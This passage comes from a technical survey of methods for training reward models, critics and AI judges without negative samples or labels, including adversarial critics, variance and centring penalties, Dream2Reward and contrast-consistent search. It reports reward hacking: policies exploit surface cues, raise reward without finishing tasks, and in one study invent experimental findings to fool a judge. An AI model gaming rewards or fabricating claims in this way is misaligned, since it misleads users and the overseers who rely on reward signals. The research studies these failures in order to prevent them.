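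The policy reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's. It may also declare a tie. On mathematics, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

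A critic maximises its reward by picking an answer as the expert's when it is more than 55% confident and declaring a tie otherwise. If the policy's final answer is identical to the expert's, the critic has no basis for choosing, so it declares a tie and the policy receives 0.6. A wrong answer gives the policy a higher reward than this only if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time.

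A critic that always declares a tie is a constant scorer. It earns 0.55, less than the 1 available to a critic that can recognise the expert, but always declaring a tie is the best strategy for a critic that can't. Cai and colleagues saw this collapse when they removed either of two parts of the method. Without reasoning before the verdict, the critic declared a tie every time. Without a *replay buffer*, a store of past outputs that supplies half of the critic's training pairs, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. The policy apparently cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic ended up always declaring a tie.

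The next table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.8 to 1.9 points.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 50.9% |
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
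| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Untrained policy | 29.6% |

The policy's reward also varied much more during training when the critic judged single answers. Cai and colleagues explain that such a critic has nothing to compare an answer with, so it ends up guessing as the policy approaches the expert. The evidence for allowing ties is weaker, because the difference of 2.7 points is about what chance could produce in a test set of 635 problems. The full critic did use the option, however, declaring a tie for about 70% of pairs. The two versions in which the critic collapsed still beat the untrained policy, possibly because accuracy was measured at the checkpoint that did best on validation data, not at the last one.

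RARO did better than every other method that used no checker. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it scored 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 49.3% for the next best method without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. The gap to training with a checker was smaller on Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24 (54.4% against 57.7%). On poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model fine-tuned on the human poems.

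Using the trained critic to choose among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, in a knockout tournament, also raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from about 58% to 68%. A critic that had learned only to recognise where an answer came from should not have been able to do this, because all 16 answers came from the policy.

### Putting policy text on both sides

A scorer can't use "Sure!" as a shortcut if the word is equally common among positives and negatives. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their training sets on this principle. Their method, R-AIRL, needs experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. For each prompt, it sorts the texts as follows:

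- **Positives** are the expert's solution and any policy solution that ends in the same answer.
- **Negatives** are policy solutions that end in a different answer, and copies of the expert's solution with an error added.

Output E would be a positive here because it matches the reference. A corrupted expert solution that arrives at 398 would be a negative, so an expert's style doesn't guarantee a high score either.

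The critic gives each token a probability D of belonging to a positive solution, and the token's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). Developers can train the critic on the last token only, on every 15th token or on every token. Fanconi and colleagues first train the critic alone for 250 steps, then alternate between training the critic and training the policy.

The best version for each combination of model and data set beat fine-tuning on the expert's solutions in seven of nine cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, it reached 85.8% accuracy, against 70.1% for fine-tuning. Training the critic on every token gave only 38.4% in the same setting. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this low score to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. In some runs the learned reward rose, or the critic's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting improvement in the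 policy's answers. They therefore treat critic accuracy near 50% as a good sign only if the policy's accuracy on held-out problems is also rising.

R-AIRL avoids a verifier only in a narrow sense, because it compares the policy's answer with the expert's, as a checker for these tasks would. The method therefore doesn't carry over to poems or essays, where two good answers rarely match. Like an outcome verifier, it also treats a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning as a positive. But unlike an answer check, the critic scores each part of the reasoning. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of the change in up to 86% of cases, 30 percentage points above chance. This test may overstate the critic's ability, because some of the negatives it was trained on were also edited solutions.

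### A separate judge that sometimes stops learning

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) return to the simple form of the loop, which uses single answers and treats every policy output as a negative sample. They call it Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Their judge is a separate language model, so it can be much larger than the policy.

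The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, and the judge reads only the prompt and the answer. The judge produces a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability of A is the policy's reward. Badly formatted outputs get a reward of 0 and are left out of the judge's training data, so the judge can't learn to spot them. The judge is trained with cross-entropy and the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours outputs that score above the average for their prompt.

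An *update gate* keeps the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. After a warm-up, the judge skips training whenever a moving average of its accuracy is above a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. It trains again after at most 20 or 50 skipped steps, so that it doesn't fall too far behind the policy. The gate limits training whether the judge's high accuracy comes from a shortcut or from judging correctness well. When each prompt has one correct answer, a perfect judge of correctness has an accuracy of 1 − a/2, where a is the policy's accuracy. With a threshold of 75%, the gate would therefore limit even a perfect judge's training while the policy is right less than half the time.

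| | RARO | R-AIRL | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Reference answers | Reference answers with reasoning | Reference answers |
| What the scorer reads | Two answers | One solution with its reasoning | One answer |
| Does the scorer reason first? | Yes | No | No |
| Correct policy outputs | Earn a tie if they match | Count as positives | Count as negatives |
| Main protection against a useless score | Ties and replay | Both sources on both sides | Update gate and a large judge |

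Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with known answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing a Countdown solution as code, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. They hid the correctness checks from the judge and the policy. The scores below are accuracies, except that Countdown gives 0.2 for a submission that has a valid format but fails. Brackets show the judge's size in billions of parameters.

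| Task and size of policy | Checker as reward | Judge the size of the policy | Larger judge | Fine-tuning on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) | 0.005 |
| Countdown, 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) | 0.945 |

The larger judges beat the checker on formulas and matched it on multiplication and Countdown, where their small leads are within the margin of error. A checker gives no signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, but the judge can still favour the less wrong ones. Bou and colleagues suggest that this explains RAL's lead on formulas, where the untrained policy was weakest.

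### Whether the scorer moves from surface cues to substance

Bou and colleagues argue that the loop acts as a curriculum. The judge first relies on surface cues such as length or wording. Once the policy learns to imitate these cues, they no longer separate the two sources, and the judge has to learn deeper differences.

Multiplication shows how this could work. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the product of 17 and 24 must end in 8, so a judge that checks only the last digit would reject 407 but accept 398. Once the policy always gets the last digit right, the judge needs a better test, such as the remainder after division by 9, which is 3 for the true product, 408, and 2 for 398. Nobody has shown that judges use these tests, but in the experiment, larger judges' scores tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely. The scores still did so when the judge's accuracy had fallen close to 50%, as even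 a good judge's accuracy would when the policy is usually right.

Larger judges did better on all three tasks, but this may partly reflect the greater knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry they had before training. For multiplication, the judge's prompt described reference answers as exact products, and for Countdown it listed the rules of a valid solution, so on those two tasks the judges didn't have to infer from the references what made an answer good. The formula task had no such hint, which makes it the cleanest test of learning from references. RAL beat the checker on that task, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same references beat both by a wide margin.

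Longer training helped when the judge was large enough. On multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B judges nearly matched the checker after 2,000 steps and fully matched it by 3,000. On Countdown, the 32B judge overtook the checker by 4,000 steps, while policies trained with smaller judges levelled off or got worse, apparently because those judges could no longer detect any differences. The comparison with the checker is less certain because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines, so some of its gain may come from the extra steps. Cai and colleagues always used a critic the same size as the policy, and the gap to the checker on DeepMath was 9.6, 6.7 and 8.7 points at three model sizes, with no clear sign of closing.

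The case for continuing to train the judge is stronger. In one experiment, the references were biomedical abstracts, but the prompt asked the policy only for a plausible research abstract. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, the reward rose steadily while the outputs converged on one subject. By the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, even though Haiku's prompt said that the real abstracts were biomedical. When a Qwen3-14B judge was trained alongside the policy, the policy wrote almost only biomedical abstracts, on varied subjects. The two judges also differed in model and reward format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Still, a judge that had kept learning could have learned to treat oysters as a sign that an abstract was generated.

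Open-ended writing is harder to assess because a more convincing imitation may not be a better text. In the largest experiment, a 32B policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles alone, and a 235B model judged them. Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer and computed rewards from a slowly changing average of the judge's weights. The judge's accuracy on new outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high, so it could still detect the policy's earlier exploits.

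People with biomedical training then compared a real abstract with a generated one and guessed which was generated. They were wrong 55% of the time for the trained model's abstracts, compared with 44% for its abstracts before training and 37% for those by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the commercial models tested. Five language models were wrong only 35% of the time, so detectable differences remained. After reading a selection of the abstracts, Bou and colleagues also report that later ones had more coherent hypotheses and aims.

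The policy also learned to make things up, because real grant abstracts often mention preliminary findings and it had none. One of its most convincing abstracts, about a treatment for acute kidney injury, includes a made-up finding that the applicants' nanomedicine had already outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. The judge couldn't penalise this because it was given only a title and an abstract. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge could check the abstract against them.

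## Preventing collapse without negative samples

Without negative samples, a regularisation term has to prevent collapse by limiting how much of the output space can score high.

*Score matching*, one of the methods that Dawid and LeCun list, prevents collapse without negative samples when outputs vary continuously, as images and robot positions do. Its loss at each training example is half the squared slope of the energy minus the curvature. A constant energy has no slope or curvature, so its loss is 0. A bowl-shaped energy k(y − μ)²/2, centred on data with mean μ and variance v, has an average loss of k²v/2 − k. At k = 1/v this reaches its minimum of −1/(2v), which is lower than the constant's loss. But the loss depends only on the energy close to the training examples, so a second low-energy region far away doesn't increase it. The method also doesn't apply directly to text, because no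 output lies halfway between "408" and "409".

Other regularisation terms only stop scores from drifting or growing, and a constant scorer can satisfy those perfectly.

### Variance and covariance penalties

The variance term in VICReg, the penalty for image and video encoders mentioned earlier, is

max(0, 1 − √Var(vᵢ)),

where vᵢ is one of the encoder's features and the variance is over a batch of examples. A developer could apply the same term to a scorer's output. A constant scorer would then have a penalty of 1, and a scorer whose outputs have a standard deviation of at least 1 would have none.

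The square root matters when a scorer is close to collapse. If two outputs score m + d and m − d, their variance is d², whose slope in d is 2d and vanishes as the scores converge. Their standard deviation is d, whose slope stays at 1 however small d is. Contrastive losses lack this guarantee, and *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* argues for explicit regularisation on that basis.

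Features can vary and still duplicate one another. For example, a hundred features that all measure length would each pass the variance test. VICReg therefore also penalises the covariance between each pair of features. A single score has nothing to covary with, so this penalty can apply only to a scorer's internal features or to a scorer with several outputs. Penalising covariance between outputs could do harm, because qualities such as clarity and correctness may really be correlated.

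The spread of the scores doesn't determine which outputs score high. Suppose a developer trains a scorer with log loss on output A from the multiplication example and applies the variance penalty to the scores of all four outputs. The table shows two possible results.

| Output | Useful scorer | Scorer that favours long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 6 | 6 |
| B: "398" | 3 | 6 |
| C: long and off topic | 3 | 9 |
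| D: empty | 3 | 6 |

Both scorers have a standard deviation of 1.30, so the variance penalty is zero for both, and both have a log loss of 0.0025 on A. The objective therefore doesn't favour the useful one. The variance penalty also stays the same if every score changes sign, so it can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. If the batch contains only correct outputs, the penalty pushes their scores apart even though they should all be the same.

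Image encoders have an extra safeguard because their training also pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same picture, so the features that vary have to reflect something stable about the picture. A scorer needs a comparable constraint to tie the spread of its scores to quality, and that usually requires labels.

### Architectures that rule out a constant

This problem arose in anomaly detection before language-model judges existed, because the training data often contain only normal examples. Deep SVDD, a method from 2018, trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed centre and treats a large distance from the centre as a sign of anomaly. A network that maps every input to the centre has zero loss. This happens if the final weights are zero and the final bias equals the centre. Bounded activation functions, such as the sigmoid, allow a similar solution, because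 a feature that saturates at 1 for every input works as a bias. Deep SVDD therefore uses no bias terms or bounded activations, and it places the centre away from the output that zero weights would give.

The small scorer from earlier shows how far this helps. Its positives are A, with f = 1.0, and "The answer is 408", with f = 0.7, and the centre is 1. With a bias, it can collapse to b = 1 and w = 0, as before. Without one, the best weight is w = 1.14, which gives these distances:

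| Output | f | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| "The answer is 408" | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| B: "398" | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C: off topic | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| D: empty | 0 | 1.00 |

The scorer hasn't collapsed, and it rejects the essay and the empty output. But the wrong answer 398 is closer to the centre than either correct answer, because its feature lies between theirs. Removing biases is also less reliable at preventing collapse in a language model, because identical instructions before every output can produce a constant feature.

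*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* rules out a constant by making the scorer generate predictions. Training starts with a random prediction ŷ₀ and moves it downhill in energy several times:

ŷᵢ₊₁ = ŷᵢ − α∇E(x, ŷᵢ).

The loss compares the final prediction with the correct one. If the energy were constant, its gradient would be zero, so the prediction would remain random and the loss would stay high.

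To shape more of the energy surface, the researchers varied the step size and the number of steps, added noise to the path and kept a replay buffer. Using extra computation to take more steps and choose the candidate with the lowest energy improved text prediction by 18.7% with all these measures, but by 0.2% without random step sizes. The points on the path partly serve as negative samples, since the energy has to fall on the way to the correct prediction. For text, though, each prediction covers only the next token, and developers have to train these models from scratch because the architecture isn't compatible with existing pretrained models.

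### Dream2Reward

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Its model predicts how the scene would change over the next half-second if the robot were succeeding. The score is how closely the actual change matches this prediction. The model is trained on successful robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment and videos of people handling objects, with no failures, synthetic negatives or progress labels.

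The model computes a score in four steps:

1. A frozen image encoder converts each video frame into a *latent*, an array of numbers that describes it.
2. A predictor reads the instruction and the last four frames before the movement, which span just under a second. It predicts the latent half a second later. Subtracting the latent at the start of the movement gives the predicted change, v.
3. The same subtraction on the real frames gives the actual change, u.
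4. The score is a·m − 0.3(1 − m), limited to the range −1 to 1.

Here a is the cosine of the angle between u and v, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. m is the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one. The next table gives some examples.

| Actual change | a | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
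| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, right distance | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A progress scorer can give a high score to a robot that drops a cup near the end of a task, because the scene may still look almost finished. Dream2Reward instead compares the drop with the movement that should have happened.

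Like plain regression, this design scores an output by its distance from a prediction, so it can't give every change the same score. The encoder must be frozen because a trainable one could map every frame to the same latent, which the predictor could then predict perfectly.

The design also has the weakness of regression: it has only one reference for each situation, so a robot that takes another valid route could score low. The predictor uses *flow matching*, which learns to turn random noise gradually into the target and could in principle represent several good futures, but Dream2Reward always starts from the same noise. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues prove that small errors in the reference have small effects. If every predicted change has a length of at least L, an error of size ε changes a·m by at most 3ε/L. However, the error itself could be large in a situation that no successful recording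 resembles.

#### Detecting failures

The first test used 400 recordings of a real robot on four tasks, with 234 successes and 166 failures. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine 0.41.

The high figures are less impressive than they look. All 200 human demonstrations succeeded, but only 34 of the robot policy's 200 attempts did. A scorer could therefore reach 0.93 just by ranking every human demonstration above every policy attempt and ordering the policy attempts at random.

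In the ablations, using only the direction or only the length gave an AUC of 0.92, and removing the instruction gave 0.80. Another ablation kept the trained predictor but scored each change by how well the predictor could reconstruct it from noise. This gave an AUC of 0.46, so a model trained on successes doesn't automatically recognise failures. It is useful here because the method compares the change it predicts with the actual change.

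A second test used RoboArena, which contains only attempts by robot policies and so avoids the difference between human and robot recordings. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues subtracted each model's median score for the task from its scores. In attempts that people had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, Dream2Reward scored 74.5% of steps below its median, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine. Its scores also depended least on elapsed time, which is evidence that it did not rely on the clock shortcut. The mutual information between score and time was 0.011 for Dream2Reward, 0.042 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.083 for Robometer.

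#### Training policies

In simulation, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs for each reward. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. Among the 20% of microwave checkpoints with the highest model reward, the true success rate was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine, whose policies were gaining reward without closing the door. They did not rerun Robometer here.

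In the real-robot experiments, each model scored a fixed set of 100 recordings per task. The researchers used those scores to train a critic that steered an existing policy. The table combines 50 trials on each of four tasks.

| Reward model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 28% |
| Dream2Reward | 34.5% |

Dream2Reward clearly improves on imitation. Its lead over Robometer is 13 successes in 200 trials, which could be due to chance, although it did better on all four tasks. So a scorer trained without negative samples can at least compete with Robometer, which learns from comparisons between better and worse attempts.

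### Centring penalties

Reward models trained on preference pairs have a different problem. As explained earlier, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the scores for each prompt, and on pairs that the model ranks correctly it keeps widening the gap. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds a centring penalty when training a reward model for mathematics:

−ln σ(s₊ − s₋) + λ(s₊ + s₋)².

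In the earlier example, right and wrong answers scored 3 and 1 for one prompt and −4 and −6 for another. The penalty shifts both pairs to 1 and −1 without changing either gap. This makes scores from different prompts easier to compare, but a score of 0 is now the midpoint of a training pair, so the better of two wrong answers still gets a positive score.

If the scorer gives every response the same score c, the loss is 0.693 + 4λc², which is smallest at c = 0. The penalty therefore favours zero over other constant scores but doesn't push the scorer to give different responses different scores. A centring penalty can complement a contrastive term such as Bradley-Terry but can't replace it. Without the Bradley-Terry term, scoring everything 0 would minimise the loss, and so would scoring the right answer −100 and the wrong one 100, because the scores sum to zero in both cases.

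The evidence that centring improves accuracy is mixed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* credits the penalty with separating good and bad solutions more clearly. Its reported scores are well separated, but the Bradley-Terry term alone also pushes them apart. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops reward models for text and images, tested a similar penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1 and left it out of the final recipe.

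#### Sum-to-zero terms

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to a whole batch. The model computes a reward by multiplying a weight vector by its hidden state, the internal features at the end of the text. Hong, Lee and colleagues found that the weight vector's length stayed close to 1 during training, while the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers kept moving further apart. They argue that uneven growth in hidden states makes the model overconfident on unfamiliar text.

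Their paper defines the penalty as the square of the batch's average score, but the gradient it derives is that of the average squared score. Scores of 100 and −100 average to zero, so the first version doesn't penalise them, while the second penalises both heavily. Combined with the Bradley-Terry loss, the second version also limits the gap between the two scores in a pair. If the penalty on a pair is λ(s₊² + s₋²)/2, the gap that minimises the total loss is about 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and below 0.1 at λ = 10. Too strong a penalty therefore almost produces the constant scorer that the contrastive term should prevent.

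To test the method, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 preference pairs, with answers from 17 language models. They tested these models on new prompts, answers from four other language models, or both, using an existing reward model's rankings as the "gold" standard. On this unfamiliar data, the penalised models agreed more closely with the gold standard. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. A policy trained with that reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat models. Every model in the comparison learned from preference pairs, so these results support using the penalty in addition to pairs.

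### Regularising hidden states

A reward model's final layer usually starts with random weights, and early training of that layer can damage the pretrained network's useful features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, reduce this damage by keeping the layer that predicts text. Both layers read the same hidden states, and the loss is

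(1 − α) × (Bradley-Terry loss) + α × (text-generation loss).

In the simplest version, the second term trains the model to generate the preferred answers, so it uses only positive samples. This term doesn't prevent a constant score, because setting the reward layer's weights to zero leaves the text-generation loss unchanged.

Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs. The next table gives its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar test sets.

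| Training pairs | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

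The gains are largest on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the entire pretrained network gave a score of only 66.4 on this test with 400,000 pairs, so the features need to change.

The regularised model was also harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues generated up to 405 answers per prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When the reward models had 7 billion parameters, the selected answers reached a gold score of 1.5 with regularisation and 0.5 without it. During reinforcement learning, the gold scores of policies trained on the ordinary reward models soon began to fall while their rewards kept rising, whereas with regularisation both rose together. The gold scores themselves came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so these results don't directly show what people would prefer.

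*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) regularises scores within an answer by encouraging neighbouring points in the text to have similar scores when the next token was likely. A model that gives everything the same score would satisfy this regulariser perfectly, so the method still depends on preference pairs to separate good answers from bad.

### Whether contrastive training needs too many negatives

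A scorer needs negatives only in regions the policy will reach, which answers Dawid and LeCun's objection that contrastive training can need exponentially many negatives in high dimensions. One of the contrastive methods they list chooses the "most offending" points, those to which the model wrongly gives low energy, so the negatives don't have to cover the space evenly.

Yang and colleagues' derivation of their regulariser offers a way to make the reply precise. They consider a policy that maximises its score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that model. The best such policy gives an output y the probability

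π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the reference model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ stays below 10⁻⁴² even if the scorer gives it a perfect score. Negatives there would be wasted.

The same formula shows where the reply is weaker. Suppose a class of bad outputs has a total probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference model. If these outputs score 1 and everything else scores 0, the best policy produces them 18% of the time. Yet a developer who draws 1,000 negatives from the reference model has only a 1% chance of including any of them. The developer therefore has to keep drawing new negatives from the policy as it changes, and a weaker KL penalty means the negatives must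 cover a wider range of outputs.

In the experiments in *Three Necessary Principles*, explicit regularisation gave image encoders features that describe pictures better. This doesn't settle whether it has the same advantage for scorers, because an encoder has to spread out all kinds of images, whereas a scorer has to separate good outputs from the bad ones it will meet.

The evidence favours keeping negative samples when training language scorers. The centring, sum-to-zero and hidden-state methods all retain preference pairs, and without those pairs their penalties would permit a constant score. The adversarial methods in the previous section found useful negatives among the policy's own outputs, without covering all possible text. Energy-Based Transformers learned to score next-token predictions without explicit negatives, but judging a whole answer is a much broader task.

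Robotics gives LeCun's view more support. RoboReward, which learned grades directly, became much worse without synthetic negatives. Dream2Reward avoided this problem by predicting a latent of about 262,000 numbers and measuring the distance from it, which is close to the methods LeCun recommends. This works partly because the next half-second of a successful movement is fairly predictable. A good essay or proof can continue in many ways, so a single predicted continuation would be a poor standard for judging others.

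## Training AI judges without correctness labels

The usual way to train an AI judge still needs labels. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the dominant method as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a known label and 0 if it doesn't.

A judge that always gives the same verdict is right only as often as that verdict is correct in its training data (the base rate), but this rate can be high. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained judges of mathematical proofs on 13,901 correct proofs and 7,003 incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every proof is right on 66% of them, compared with 50% for one that guesses at random. Early in training, accepting more proofs is therefore an easy way to gain reward.

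A judge that always gives the same verdict is also hard to correct through further training. If all eight responses that GRPO samples for a prompt say "correct", they earn the same reward and so provide no training signal.

Developers can remove the advantage of a constant verdict by balancing the classes, so that half the examples are correct. The classes should also be balanced within each recognisable kind of output. In the ProofVerifier data, 94% of the proofs that GPT-5-mini rephrased from OlympiadBench solutions are correct, so a judge could do well on them by recognising the style.

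For judges that compare two answers, developers can show each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right exactly half the time. If the reward is 1 only when the verdict is correct in both orders, and 0 otherwise, this judge always gets 0, while random guessing gets 0.25 on average. Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

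### Why agreement is not enough

Without labels, a developer might reward a judge for agreeing with itself, but the judge could then earn full reward by calling every answer correct. Suppose the judge calls an answer correct with probability p. Two independent verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. Training therefore pushes p towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

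Checking consistency between different statements is more demanding. For example, "17 × 24 is 408" and "17 × 24 is not 408" can't both be true. But a judge can satisfy many such rules without judging correctness.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied such a rule to a language model's hidden states. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A small linear classifier, called a probe, reads the model's hidden state for each text and gives the probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", the loss is

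(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could minimise the consistency term alone by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence term alone by always outputting 0. With both terms, a probe that gives every text the same probability c has a loss of (2c − 1)² + c². The lowest loss it can reach is 0.20, at c = 0.4, so a constant probability is no longer optimal.

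A probe that answers "Yes" to every question still has a loss of 0, with p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 throughout. Burns and colleagues prevent this without changing the loss, by subtracting the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe's raw scores then have the same average on both sets, so it can't score every "Yes" text high and every "No" text low. They also balanced the labels in their data.

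The last two rows of the table also show that swapping "true" and "false" for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

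#### What the probe detects

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

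In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. Two standard methods for finding structure in data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, behaved similarly even though neither uses the consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find the most prominent feature in the hidden states, whether or not that feature is knowledge.

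*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that Burns and colleagues' subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the ending "Yes" or "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be whether they are true. CCS therefore avoids a constant score but does not ensure that the score measures correctness.

### Internal coherence maximisation

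*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), adds the stronger requirement that a pretrained language model must be able to predict each label from all the others. The model can do this if, for example, the labels on a set of arithmetic answers follow correctness, but not if they follow no pattern it recognises.

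The method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of inconsistencies).

Without the second term, the method has a degenerate solution in which every example is labelled "True". After a hundred examples labelled "True", a language model will predict "True" for the next one with near certainty. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets coherence as a preference for labels with a short description under the pretrained model, and labelling everything "True" has a very short description.

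Wen and colleagues use logical rules to exclude solutions that give every example the same label. For pairs of chatbot answers, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. As in the labelled case, the data contain each comparison with the answers in both orders, so a uniform labelling breaks the rule.

For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. This rules out labelling every answer "True" but, as stated, allows labelling every answer "False". Only the language model's own expectations or the search could prevent that.

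The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the total score rises, and sometimes if it falls, which helps it escape poor labellings. Developers then train a judge on the finished labels.

The need for the logical rules depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the labels almost always became identical on Alpaca, a set of chatbot answers. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and accuracy there fell only moderately.

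The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on labels from different sources, and of CCS probes on the same data sets.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
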